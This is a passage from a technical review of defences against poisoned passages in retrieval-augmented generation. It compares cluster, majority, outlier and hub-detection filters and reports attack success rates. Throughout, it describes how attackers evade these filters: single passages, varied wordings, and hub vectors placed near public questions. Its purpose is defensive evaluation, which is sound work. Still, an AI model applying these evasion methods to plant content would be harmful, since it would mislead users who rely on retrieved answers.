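Suppose the retriever returns five passages, A to E, for the question about OpenAI's CEO. A, B and C are within 0.3 of each other, while D and E are each about 0.8 from every other passage. A, B and C might be planted texts naming Tim Cook, while D and E are honest articles about different parts of the company's history. Or A, B and C might be three newspapers' versions of one agency report naming Sam Altman, while D and E were planted by two unconnected attackers.

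| Who wrote the passages | Left by a cluster filter | Left by a majority filter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C poisoned; D, E honest | Two honest passages | Three poisoned passages |
| A, B, C honest; D, E poisoned | Two poisoned passages | Three honest passages |

The distances are the same whether the outlier or the cluster is poisoned, so a rule that uses only distances must get one of these cases wrong. A defender has to add an assumption. Majority filters use the honest-majority assumption, which is that poisoned passages make up less than half of the retrieved set.

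### The geometric median and its breaking point

A majority filter needs an estimate of where the main group lies, and the estimate must not follow the poison. The ordinary mean is a bad choice because a single distant point can drag it anywhere. The geometric median is the point x that minimises the sum of distances to all the passages:

Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖

On a line, the point with the smallest total distance to the passages is the ordinary median. If eight honest passages are at positions 1 to 8 and two poisoned ones are at 100, any point between the fifth and sixth passages minimises that total, and the usual choice is the midpoint, 5.5. If four honest passages are at 1 to 4 and six poisoned ones are at 100, the median is 100, and the honest passages are now the outliers.

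| Retrieved set | Position of the poison | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 honest, 2 poisoned | 100 | 23.6 | 5.5 |
| 8 honest, 2 poisoned | 1,000 | 203.6 | 5.5 |
| 4 honest, 6 poisoned | 100 | 61 | 100 |
| 4 honest, 6 poisoned | 1,000 | 601 | 1,000 |

When two passages are poisoned, the median stays among the clean ones however far away those two are, but when six are poisoned, the median falls exactly on the poisoned passages and the clean ones become the outliers.

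The same thing happens in hundreds of dimensions. Each passage pulls the median towards itself with equal strength at any distance, and the median rests where the pulls balance. If it moved far from eight clean passages, all eight would pull it back in nearly the same direction, and two poisoned ones could not hold it there. But six poisoned passages at one point would outweigh the other four and hold the median there. The breakdown point, the share of bad points at which an estimator can be moved anywhere, is therefore one half.

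The median becomes less accurate well before that. With four poisoned passages at 100 and six honest ones at 1 to 6, the median is still 5.5, but that is now near the upper edge of the honest group, whose middle is 3.5.

Poisoned passages can also lie close to the centre, even when the centre is estimated well. If two poisoned passages lie at 4.4 and 4.6 among clean ones at 1 to 8, the median is 4.5. The poisoned passages are the two closest to it, so a filter that drops the most distant passages keeps them both.

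### RAGSentinel

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, try to make poisoned passages stand out by measuring how each one changes an encoder's reading of the question. The encoder, BGE-M3 by default, is separate from both the retriever and the answering model. The filter works in six steps:

1. It gives the encoder the question in a short prompt that ends where an answer would begin, and records the hidden state, the vector of internal values at the last token. It repeats this with each retrieved passage added to the prompt. The difference between the two vectors is that passage's shift.
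2. It keeps only the dimensions that respond unusually strongly to at least one passage.
3. It shortens any shift that is much longer than is typical for the set.
4. It subtracts the average shift from each one, to remove the topic that all the passages share. What remains is the passage's residual.
5. It scores each residual by a weighted average of two cosine distances, one to the geometric median of all the residuals and one to the residual's nearest neighbours (four of them when k = 10).
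6. It sets a radius between one and two times the fifth-lowest score, drops every passage outside it and passes on at most the five with the lowest scores.

One published example asks where the cardiac and vasomotor centres are. The correct answer is the medulla oblongata, but two poisoned passages say the cerebellum. Their scores are 3.96 and 3.92, while the eight honest passages score between 0.41 and 2.64. The fifth-lowest score is 0.907 and the radius is 1.499, so both poisoned passages fall outside it, along with two honest fragments that don't answer the question. (A weighted average of cosine distances cannot exceed 2, so these scores must come from a different scale than the printed formula.)

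Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a geometric trace that an attacker can't remove by rewriting the text, but their examples suggest only that the score measures how unusual a passage is in its set, which can have causes other than a false claim. For a question about retirement accounts, two unpoisoned lists of frequently asked questions score 1.95 and 1.92, above one of the poisoned passages at 1.84. For a question about which network broadcast an episode of *Will & Grace*, the passage closest to the consensus describes an educational video about teenage love.

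### What the certificate guarantees

RAGSentinel has a theorem showing that its filter keeps exactly half of the retrieved passages (rounded up), all of them clean, if fewer than half are poisoned and the clean residuals are sufficiently close together and sufficiently far from the poisoned ones. For ten passages, the theorem can cover up to four poisoned ones.

Part of the proof limits how far poison can move the geometric median. Let k be the number of retrieved passages, k′ the number of poisoned ones and Δ the largest distance between any two honest residuals. The median then lies within

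k Δ / (k − 2k′)

of the honest average. The denominator reaches zero when half of the passages are poisoned, and the limit disappears.

The theorem also requires the honest average to lie further from the origin than this limit, since otherwise the direction of the median could be meaningless. That is a severe condition, because step 4 makes the residuals add up to zero. The honest and poisoned averages must then lie on opposite sides of the origin, and if D is the distance between them, the honest average is only k′D/k from the origin. The condition becomes

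D > k² Δ / (k′ (k − 2k′))

For ten retrieved passages, this gives:

| Poisoned passages | Furthest the median can move from the honest average | Distance required between the honest and poisoned averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 Δ | 12.5 Δ |
| 2 | 1.67 Δ | 8.3 Δ |
| 3 | 2.5 Δ | 8.3 Δ |
| 4 | 5 Δ | 12.5 Δ |
| 5 | No limit | No guarantee |

The average distance between the poison and the honest passages must therefore be at least eight times the largest distance between any two honest passages. Jiao and colleagues measured ordinary BGE embeddings on NQ and found that black-box poison was, on average, barely further from honest passages than honest passages were from each other. Residuals may separate the two groups better than ordinary embeddings, but a ratio of eight would require the honest passages to have almost identical effects on the encoder.

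Quan and colleagues do not report how often the theorem's conditions hold. When they do hold, every poisoned passage scores higher than every honest one. This is not true in the retirement example, so the conditions fail there, but the filter still removed both poisoned passages. The certificate describes an ideal case, so the evidence for the filter has to come from its test results.

### Results with one poisoned passage in ten

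The main tests put one poisoned passage among ten, which suits a majority filter. Each cell gives the figure without a defence, then the figure with RAGSentinel. The attack is PoisonedRAG, and accuracy is measured on questions with no attack.

| Question set | ASR, Llama 3.1 8B | Clean accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | ASR, Mistral 7B | Clean accuracy, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 38% → 3% | 78% → 71% | 40% → 4% | 71% → 69% |
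| HotpotQA | 51% → 6% | 76% → 61% | 60% → 9% | 73% → 68% |
| MS MARCO | 32% → 5% | 86% → 72% | 34% → 5% | 82% → 82% |

With RAGSentinel, the attack success rate (ASR) never exceeded 11% across three attacks and three answering models. When two different attacks each contributed one passage, so that the poison had no common origin, the ASR never exceeded 12%, compared with up to 82% for undefended systems. TrustRAG left higher ASRs with Llama under PoisonedRAG, between 8% and 19%, but its clean accuracy was 10 to 17 points higher than RAGSentinel's. TrustRAG's later stages also use the model's own knowledge, so filtering alone does not explain the accuracy gap.

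The number of passages RAGSentinel discards helps explain its loss of accuracy. Quan and colleagues report that it wrongly flags only 3% to 6% of honest passages under PoisonedRAG, but they count only those outside the radius. The filter passes on at most five of ten passages, so it removes at least 44% of the honest ones when one is poisoned, and at least half of a clean set.

Protection weakens as the poison share rises, even while honest passages remain in the majority. Averaged over the three question sets, the results were:

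| Poisoned passages among ten | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 68% |
| 2 | 12% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 53% |
| 4 | 36% | 44% |

Quan and colleagues also gave an attacker full knowledge of the procedure. The attacker generated 50 candidate passages per question and chose the one that best evaded a particular step. The ASR rose only slightly, to 11% at most. The simulation used BGE-M3, the same encoder as the default filter, so the attacker had better information than the threat model assumes. But picking from 50 finished passages is a weaker attack than optimising a passage directly against the score.

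### PRA-RAG: the smallest ball

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, look for a majority among combinations of passages. Their filter retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins each group's three embeddings end to end into one vector and measures the angles between these vectors. For each vector, it finds the smallest ball around it that contains more than half of the 56 vectors. It selects the three passages whose vector has the smallest such ball. The filter then averages their embeddings, giving more weight to passages that resemble the question, and passes the average to the model in place of the text.

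Poisoning can move the centre by at most 2R, where R is the radius of a ball around the original centre that still covers more than half of the combinations after the attacker has replaced some passages. The smallest ball that covers more than half of the poisoned set has a radius of at most R, because the ball around the original centre already covers that many. Since each ball contains more than half of the same combinations, they must share at least one. Both centres lie within R of that shared combination, so they are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact centre takes a lot of computation, so Tan and colleagues use an approximation whose bound is 3R̂, where R̂ is the approximate radius.

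This limits how far the chosen vector can move, but the limit is loose. Tan and colleagues report average bounds under attack of 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. For Mistral 7B on NQ under PoisonedRAG, the bound is 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Vectors that far apart can represent quite different texts, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same.

Working with combinations also lowers the poison share that the method can tolerate. One poisoned passage among eight leaves 35 of the 56 combinations clean, but two leave only 20, which is no longer a majority. For large retrieved sets and groups of three, a clean majority requires

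(1 − poison share)³ > ½

which puts the limit at about 21% instead of 50%. The main tests describe their poison share as 20%, rounded down, which for eight passages means one, or 12.5%.

Tan and colleagues say in their threat model that the method does not need clean and poisoned passages to be geometrically separate. In their appendix, however, they assume a gap between clean combinations and those containing poison, and concede that without this gap no geometric majority rule can guarantee a clean choice.

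In the tests, the attack success rate (ASR) of PoisonedRAG with Mistral 7B fell from 46% to 1% on NQ, from 18% to 1% on MS MARCO and from 48% to 3% on HotpotQA. Passage selection explains only part of the drop, because the ASRs were 9%, 4% and 11% when the model received the text of the chosen passages instead of their averaged embedding. Averaging three embeddings may blur a false claim too much for the model to repeat it, but it can also blur a correct answer. Accuracy on HotpotQA under attack was 37% with the averaged embedding and 41% with the text.

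In a larger test, ASRs were also low where the guarantee does not apply. With four poisoned passages among 20, only 560 of the 1,140 groups of three are clean, just under half, yet the ASR was at most 2%. Either the poisoned combinations were too scattered to form a small ball of their own, or the averaging accounted for much of the reduction in ASR.

### TRIS: a second encoder

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) applies the majority rule to a much larger retrieved set of 50 passages. The first of its three layers embeds the passages again with MiniLM, which has a different design from the retriever, Contriever. An attacker who optimised the poison against Contriever would have no control over where it lands in MiniLM's embeddings. This layer then runs K-means with three clusters and keeps the largest. The second layer deletes passages whose opening words nearly repeat the question,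 and the third uses a language model to check for claims that contradict what the model learned in training.

With the first two layers active and five poisoned passages per question, the ASR of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 67% to 3% on NQ, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Testing the layers separately on NQ shows how little of this came from clustering:

| Active layers | ASR, black-box | ASR, white-box |
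|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Wording check | 4% | about 71% |
| Both | 3% | 53% |

The wording check works so well because black-box PoisonedRAG puts the question at the start of every poisoned passage. Attackers can evade the check by paraphrasing the question, which hardly affects retrieval. On NQ, an average of 4.97 of the five paraphrased passages still reached the top 50.

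Bin Munir and colleagues then tested whether clustering's benefit came from the second encoder by replacing MiniLM with Contriever itself, changing nothing else. Against paraphrased poison, the ASR on NQ was 32% with MiniLM and 33% with Contriever. On HotpotQA, it was 44% and 53%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they report this as a negative result about their own design. The comparison does not establish whether clustering is useful with either encoder, but the clustering layer had some effect, since the same attack without a defence had ASRs of 45% on NQ and 77% on HotpotQA.

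The clustering layer appears to be poor at selecting which passages to remove. On NQ, it dropped about 17 of the 50 passages, but 2.51 of the 4.97 retrieved poisoned ones survived. It removed about 49% of the poisoned passages and about 32% of the honest ones. Deleting the same number of passages at random would have removed about a third of the poisoned ones.

TRIS also failed badly when it retrieved only five passages. With three groups, the ASR was 93% and accuracy was 9%. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to K-means, which is unreliable on so few points. Another likely cause is that five poisoned passages can fill the whole retrieved set. If TRIS correctly deleted all five, it would then restore them, because it returns the unfiltered passages whenever its layers have deleted everything.

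### Failure before the halfway point

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured where a defence that relies on an honest majority stops working. Their defence has three layers and, unlike the three above, is not a geometric filter. The first layer screens the wording and statistics of each document when it enters the collection. The second re-ranks retrieved passages by trust, considering their provenance and deliberately giving less weight to closeness in embedding space. In the third, language models from three vendors read the same passages and vote on the answer.

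Mohanty and colleagues calculated that the last two layers would work until half of the retrieved passages were poisoned. When they raised the share step by step, the layers failed at 21%. Their thresholds were 0.214, 0.251 and 0.558, depending on the collection. Over 100 questions, the attack success rate was 13% when a fifth of the retrieved passages were poisoned and 42% when two fifths were. Agreement among the three models did not reveal the poisoning. It reached 0.96 while the attack success rate approached 99%, because all three models had received the same poisoned text.

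These thresholds can't be transferred to RAGSentinel or TRIS, which compute different things, but they illustrate a weakness in counting honest passages. A passage is honest if no attacker wrote it, even if it is irrelevant to the question. If five passages include one that is poisoned, one that states the correct answer and three that are irrelevant, honest passages outnumber poisoned ones four to one, but each of the two competing answers is supported by only one passage.

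### Retrieving enough passages

An operator can make a majority of clean passages more likely by retrieving more passages. If every poisoned passage is retrieved, an attacker needs 26 to make up most of a top-50 and six for a top-10, but only three for a top-5, which is easy to achieve. In the NQ test by Li and colleagues, a majority filter would have started with a poisoned majority on more than half of the questions.

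Retrieving more passages also brings in less relevant ones, so the clean passages vary more and a poisoned one is harder to distinguish from them. In tests of RAGSentinel with one poisoned passage, increasing the retrieved set from 8 to 18 passages lowered the attack success rate from 8% to 2% on HotpotQA, but only from 5% to 3% on NQ and from 10% to 8% on MS MARCO. Clean passages outnumbered the poisoned one by 7 to 1 in the smaller set and 17 to 1 in the larger, so most of the remaining failures on NQ and MS MARCO did not depend on the size of the majority.

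## Can poison be found by comparing it with the whole collection?

Comparison with the whole collection works best against a poisoned passage that is retrieved for many different questions. It can also detect a passage aimed at one question, but only if the defender has a clean reference set for that kind of question, and the evidence for this is thinner. Thousands or millions of stored embeddings show where clean passages usually lie, so even a single poisoned passage can stand out. But the number of false alarms grows with the collection, and a test that wrongly flags 1% of clean passages would flag about 88,000 in MS MARCO.

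### Distance from the centroid

The simplest comparison uses the centroid, the average of all the embeddings in the collection. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, scores each document x by

d(x) = 1 − cos(e, ē)

where e is the document's embedding and ē is the centroid. A high score means that the document points away from the collection's usual direction.

Thornton tried this test on two collections: 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. The attacks planted pairs of documents that together led a model to give harmful advice, such as how to bypass a company's login system. Three other tests ran on the same collections. The table gives the best F1 of each (a perfect score is 1):

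| Test | What it measures | FEVER | Security Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Angle from the collection's average | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Clustering | Documents that appear together unusually often | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Keywords | How rare a document's words are in the collection | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Query pattern | Share of a document's retrievals that come from sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

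All four tests did much worse on the security site. Text about disabling a login check is unusual in an encyclopedia but ordinary among posts on computer security. The centroid test had an F1 of 0.014, which means that even if it caught every planted document, more than 99% of the documents it flagged were legitimate. The query-pattern test did best on both collections. It uses how often a document is retrieved and for which questions, not where its embedding lies, but the operator has to decide in advance which questions are sensitive.

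Thornton calls these detection results exploratory, and the comparison uses only nine attacks per collection. The keyword figures also conflict. Thornton reports elsewhere in the paper that this test caught two thirds of the planted documents on the security site while raising about 68 alerts, which would give an F1 of at least 0.05. The large gap between the collections is more credible than any single score.

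### Mahalanobis distance

Centroid distance treats all directions alike, but embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the embeddings in a collection have a standard deviation of 2 from east to west and only 0.2 from north to south. A passage 2 units east of the centre is only one standard deviation out, which is typical. A passage 1 unit north is closer to the centre but five standard deviations out, where unpoisoned passages are rarely found.

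Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. In the example the two directions vary independently, so the formula divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction. The eastern passage scores 2²/4 = 1 and the northern one 1²/0.04 = 25.

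The covariance matrix is hard to estimate in high dimensions. For an encoder with 768 dimensions, it has 295,296 distinct entries. If the defender has fewer than 769 honest passages, the sample does not vary at all in some directions, and the matrix has no inverse. With somewhat more passages, the inverse exists but is unstable, because the estimates of the smallest variances are too low and the formula divides by them.

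The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_β = (1 − β) S + β (tr(S)/d) I

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr(S)/d is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the variances of 4 and 0.04 in the example become 3.80 and 0.24, and the northern passage scores 4.2 instead of 25. At β = 1 the score depends only on ordinary distance from the centre, so the eastern passage looks more suspicious than the northern one. A defender therefore wants just enough shrinkage to make the inverse stable.

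### A test on medical collections

In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this distance to protect medical question answering. In their attack, a poisoned document is a question followed by the text the attacker wants to plant, such as a false diagnosis or somebody's personal details. Across 225 combinations of collection, retriever, question set and planted text, the poisoned document ranked among the top 2 results for 58% to 100% of the questions.

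Xian and colleagues explain that the added text shifts the embedding almost at right angles to the question (they measured average angles of 93 to 99 degrees), so its dot product with the question hardly changes. Clean retrieved passages lie surprisingly far from the question, and they describe these passages as nearly perpendicular to it. A poisoned document that stays close to the question should then be nearly perpendicular to the clean passages too, and should stand out when the distance measure accounts for how the clean embeddings are spread.

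The measured angles fit this account only loosely. Honest passages were about 70 degrees from the question with Contriever and between 41 and 53 degrees with MedCPT, a biomedical retriever. The MedCPT angles, which correspond to cosines of 0.60 to 0.75, are far from perpendicular. But the test can work without right angles as long as the poison lies in a direction where honest passages vary little.

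To apply the test, the defender estimates the mean and covariance from clean documents related to the questions that need protection. The test flags any new document whose distance exceeds that of 95% of the clean ones. It detected over 98% of the poisoned documents with MedCPT and with SPECTER, a retriever for scientific papers, while a norm test detected fewer than half. It also caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's passages. Heavier shrinkage reduced detection slightly, from 99% at β = 0.01 to between 95% and 98% at β = 0.2.

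With Contriever, the norm test did about as well as Mahalanobis distance, at over 95%. Xian and colleagues suggest this is because Contriever gives longer texts vectors with larger norms, and the poisoned documents differed in length from the clean ones. An attacker could remove that signal by writing documents of the usual length.

The main gap in this evidence is that Xian and colleagues don't report how often the test flags honest documents outside the clean reference set. The threshold is set to flag 5% of that set. Their PubMed sample has about two million abstracts, so a 5% rate there would mean about 100,000 false alarms. If an attacker had planted 500 documents and the test caught 98% of them, fewer than one in 200 flagged documents would be poisoned.

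The distance may partly measure whether a text reads like a question, because every poisoned document began with one and textbook paragraphs and abstracts seldom do. If so, the test would flag a harmless page of frequently asked questions and might miss a poisoned document whose question had been reworded as a statement. Xian and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

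### One-class classifiers

Mahalanobis distance assumes that honest embeddings form one stretched, roughly oval cloud. A one-class classifier can learn a more irregular boundary from honest examples alone, and it flags whatever falls outside. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) usually compares two embeddings with the function

K(x, y) = exp(−γ ‖x − y‖²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting γ controls how fast it falls. A passage lies inside the boundary if it is similar enough to the training examples.

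*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a very small collection of 60 rules for a language model that directs simulated military drones and robots. The rules fall into three categories of 20, covering workflow, rules of engagement and the machines' capabilities. A single poisoned rule reached the top 3 search results for 17 of 20 test commands.

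The one-class SVM found all 24 poisoned rules in the test and wrongly flagged one honest rule. K-means and isolation forest, which flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, each found 13. DBSCAN and the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, found none, because the poisoned rules were not in a sparse region.

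The full defence, CLD-KB, adds a test based on the three categories. It measures the distance from a rule to the nearest member of each category, then subtracts the smallest of the three distances from the largest. A legitimate rule should be close to its own category and far from at least one other, which gives a large difference. The poisoned rules mixed the vocabulary of all three categories, so their differences were small. CLD-KB found all 24 poisoned rules with no false alarms.

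These scores are little guide to how new honest rules would fare, because the test used the same 60 honest rules that had defined what was normal. This is a serious problem for the SVM at the printed settings. Solanki and colleagues rescale each of the 768 dimensions to a standard deviation of 1, so the average squared distance between two of the rules is about 1,560, and they set γ to 0.1. The similarity of a typical pair is then exp(−156), which is effectively zero. A new honest rule would therefore fall outside the boundary, as a poisoned one does, unless it nearly repeated an existing rule.

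The category test has a similar flaw. As printed, its formula compares each honest rule with a set that includes the rule itself, so the distance to its own category is zero, which automatically makes the difference larger. The category test also can't have removed the SVM's false alarm, because CLD-KB flags a rule if either test does, so the SVM must have used a different cut-off when it ran alone. For a fixed set of 60 rules, an operator could check each retrieved rule against an approved list.

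### Hubs

A hub is a vector that appears among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubs arise naturally in high-dimensional spaces, where a few unpoisoned passages appear in far more results than average and many never appear at all. An attacker can also plant a hub to put the same text in front of many users. The passages that Zhong and colleagues optimised against Contriever are extreme examples of planted hubs.

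A scanner looks for hubs by running a large sample of queries and counting how often each stored item appears in the top k. With 10,000 queries, k = 20 and 5,000 items, there are 200,000 results, so the average item appears 40 times. An item that appears for a fifth of the queries appears 2,000 times.

The hubness z-score expresses how unusual a count h is. The ordinary z-score uses the mean and standard deviation, which a large hub distorts, so the robust version uses medians:

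z = (h − median) / (1.48 × MAD)

The MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the counts from their own median. The factor 1.48 is commonly used to put the result on the scale of ordinary standard deviations. If seven items have counts of 30, 35, 38, 40, 42, 45 and 2,000, the median is 40 and the MAD is 5, so the last item has a robust z-score of about 265. Its ordinary z-score is only 2.4, because its own count inflates the standard deviation.

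### The Adversarial Hubness Detector

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source scanner built around this score. The scanner gives more weight to appearances near the top of the ranking and also measures how evenly an item's appearances are spread across topics. The evaluation sets an alert budget, which is the share of the collection that a person will review, starting with the highest scores. Recall is the share of planted hubs that are among the reviewed items.

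| Collection | Items | Planted hubs | Alert budget | Items reviewed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 and MS-COCO (images, separate tests) | About 5,000 each | 10 each | 0.2% | 10 | 90% |
| Food-101 and MS-COCO (images, separate tests) | About 5,000 each | 10 each | 0.4% | 20 | 100% |
| FiQA (financial text) | 5,005 | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 100% |

At a budget of 0.2%, nine of the ten alerts were correct, but that budget happened to match the number of hubs, which an operator would not know. At 0.4%, the scan found every hub, but half of the alerts were false. Habler and colleagues also optimised the hub vectors directly. An attacker who can submit only text would probably produce weaker hubs, which would capture fewer queries but also stand out less.

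The z-score loses power when poison makes up much of the collection, because the planted items then shift the median and the MAD. Habler and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a random planted hub scores higher than a random legitimate item. The AUC was 1.00 on all five collections they tested when planted hubs made up 2% or less of the items. At 10%, it ranged from 0.76 on a collection of program code to 1.00 on MS-COCO. A poisoning campaign that large should be easy to notice in other ways.

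In a test without an attack, the scanner scored all of a million MS MARCO passages below 10, whereas the hubs in the small collections had scored 13 to 17. A cut-off at 10 would therefore have raised no false alarms. But the million passages included no planted hub, so the test does not show that one would score above 10 there.

If the scan of the million passages again used 10,000 queries, at least 800,000 passages never appeared in any result. The median and MAD of the counts would then both be zero, so the z-score could not be computed without some adjustment.

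### Why a hub scan misses an attack on one question

A PoisonedRAG passage only has to appear for one question and its close variants. The sample queries in a scan may not include that question, and if they do, the passage appears only once. The average item in the tests above appeared 40 times, so the poisoned passage would appear much less often than most. Habler and colleagues accept that the scanner may miss attacks with few appearances.

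A scan across all topics can miss attacks aimed at only one. On a spread score where 1 means an even spread across topics, planted hubs aimed at a single topic scored 0.06, compared with 0.92 for those aimed at all queries. In one test, Habler and colleagues mixed ten single-topic hubs with 15 harmless hubs that attracted queries of every kind. The scan was allowed ten alerts, and all ten went to harmless hubs. The single-topic hubs still scored above nearly all ordinary items (AUC 0.995), and a scan limited to queries on the right topic found all of them.

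Narrowing the scan further does not help detect poison aimed at a single question. The operator would have to run a separate scan for every question an attacker might choose, and a scan with one query shows only which passages that query retrieves. The operator is then back to comparing the passages in one retrieved set.

### When the attacker's vectors avoid the sample

A hub scan also depends on whether its sample queries resemble real ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, tested an attack that places vectors near centroids, where they become neighbours of many queries. Depending on the encoder, poisoning 1% of the stored vectors filled 68% to 77% of the top-10 results with poison on HotpotQA, 47% to 58% on NQ and 30% to 55% on MS MARCO. One per cent is a lot of poison, about 52,000 vectors for HotpotQA, but a tenth of that still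 filled 41% of the top-10 results on HotpotQA with Contriever.

Li and colleagues then tested a simple hub detector. It uses a small sample of stored vectors as queries and counts how often each vector appears in the results. It then deletes any vector that appears more than twice as often as the median, which it takes only over vectors that appear at least once. This avoids a median of zero. The table shows the poison's share of the top-10 results before and after the deletion, with Contriever as the encoder:

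| Collection | Attacker used the exported collection | Attacker used public questions instead |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% → 7% | 93% → 92% |
| MS MARCO | 55% → 2% | 39% → 17% |
| NQ | 53% → 2% | 81% → 68% |

The detector worked well against an attacker who had a copy of the collection, and retrieval recall stayed at about 95%. The detector largely failed against an attacker who had no copy and relied on a surrogate dataset of public questions. Li and colleagues explain that questions occupy a somewhat different region of the embedding space from stored passages. The surrogate attack puts its vectors near the questions, so a sample of stored passages seldom reaches them.

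The same gap makes the surrogate attack effective. It took more than 30% of the top-10 results on 10 of 14 collections, and in the other four, questions and passages lay close together. Detection is therefore weakest where the attack works best. The scanner by Habler and colleagues may have the same weakness, because in its benchmark tests it drew half of its queries from stored items and half from cluster centroids. It can also use real user questions, which would make better sample queries, but neither study tested this against the surrogate attack.

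SeCon-RAG, an earlier defence, includes a filter based on centroid distance that showed the same pattern. It flags vectors too close to the centre of a cluster, whereas Thornton's test flags those too far from the centre of the collection. On HotpotQA, SeCon-RAG's filter caught 98.3% of the planted vectors when the attacker had used the exported collection and 13.5% when the attacker had used public questions. A defender who relies on centroid distance must therefore guess which centre to measure from and whether poison will lie near it or far from it.

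An operator can also transform the embeddings to weaken hubs without deleting anything. Li and colleagues tried three methods, and the best one subtracts the average embedding and rescales every vector to length 1. It cut the poison's share of the results to between 2% and 12%, but retrieval recall fell to between 59% and 77%. Another method kept recall at 86% or more but left the poison with at least 65% of the results.

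All of these attacks require the attacker to supply vectors, for example in a public dataset with precomputed embeddings. An operator can remove such vectors by recomputing the embeddings from the text. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often, but they put the fee for 138 million passages at about $166 with OpenAI's smaller embedding model, which seems modest for a single check on imported data. Recomputing offers no protection against an attacker who submits text rather than vectors, because the operator's own encoder then produces the poisoned passage's embedding.

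## How do attackers avoid forming a cluster?

Attackers can avoid forming a cluster by planting only one passage per question, or by making several passages different enough that a filter does not group them. A single passage gets past most cluster filters but misleads the answering model less often than several do. Designers of three filters tested sets of varied passages and found an attack success rate (ASR) between 5% and 23%, while outside researchers reached 29% against one of the filters. The designers' tests gave the attacker little chance to search for a better set of passages, so a more persistent attacker could probably do better.

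### A single passage

A cluster filter can compare a lone poisoned passage only with honest ones. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit in TrustRAG and leave such passages to its second stage, where the language model checks the surviving text against its own knowledge. They tested PoisonedRAG with one planted passage per question and five passages retrieved. The table gives the ASR:

| Answering model | Question set | No defence | Clustering stage only | Both stages |
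|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 81% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MS MARCO | 70% | 47% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | NQ | 39% | 35% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | MS MARCO | 24% | 24% | 8% |

Clustering alone made almost no difference to attack success rates for GPT-4o. Llama's rates fell by more than 20 points, but the detection scores suggest that clustering was not the main cause. With the BGE encoder on NQ, the clustering stage had an F1 of 3 out of 100 when the attacker planted one passage, compared with about 90 to 98 when the attacker planted more. It therefore hardly ever deleted the single poisoned passage, although it deleted 14% of the honest ones. The paper does not explain why Llama's rates still fell.

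The lone poisoned passage gets through largely because of the wording check. Removing the check raised F1 on NQ to 27.5, but the filter then deleted almost half of the clean passages.

Zhou and colleagues also tried two other single-passage attacks, prompt injection and Adversarial Decoding, which searches for readable text that serves several of the attacker's aims at once. Across the 27 combinations of three attacks, three question sets and three answering models, clustering alone lowered the ASR in 13, left it unchanged in five and raised it in nine. The smaller changes may be due to chance, but deleting clean passages can raise the ASR because the answering model then has fewer passages to draw on besides the poisoned one. With both stages, the ASR never exceeded 18%.

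The full procedure also worked against a jamming attack, which plants one passage to make the system refuse to answer. With Llama on NQ, it cut the attack success rate from 20–23% to at most 2%. That test did not run the clustering stage separately, so it does not show whether clustering helped.

GuardRAG cannot delete a poisoned passage by itself, because its minimum group size is three. Jiao and colleagues list small numbers of poisoned passages as a limitation, and their main tests use three or five.

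RAGDefender has no minimum group size. Kim and colleagues tested it against one planted passage per HotpotQA question and measured an attack success rate of 20% with Vicuna 7B, the same as when poisoned and honest passages were equal in number. They do not report the single-passage success rate without the defense, so it is unclear how much RAGDefender reduced it.

A single poisoned passage can succeed more often than ten against a cluster filter. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested CorruptRAG, a single-passage attack, against TrustRAG. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, the attack success rate (ASR) was 30%. It fell to 8% with ten CorruptRAG passages per question, because their embeddings formed a tighter cluster. The paper also compared the single CorruptRAG passage with ten PoisonedRAG passages across three answering models and three question sets. The single passage had the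 higher ASR in all nine combinations, at 15% to 36% compared with 6% to 14%.

Planting one passage misleads some models much less often than planting several. Without a defence, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 39% of NQ questions when Zhou and colleagues planted one PoisonedRAG passage, and to 80% when they planted five. The difference was smaller for Llama, whose rates were 73% and 98%.

### Different wordings

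An attacker who wants the force of several passages can vary how they are written. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG against false passages that differed in meaning, reasoning and style, with Mistral Nemo 12B answering NQ questions. The table compares these with PoisonedRAG's original false passages, in both cases with the two stages of TrustRAG running:

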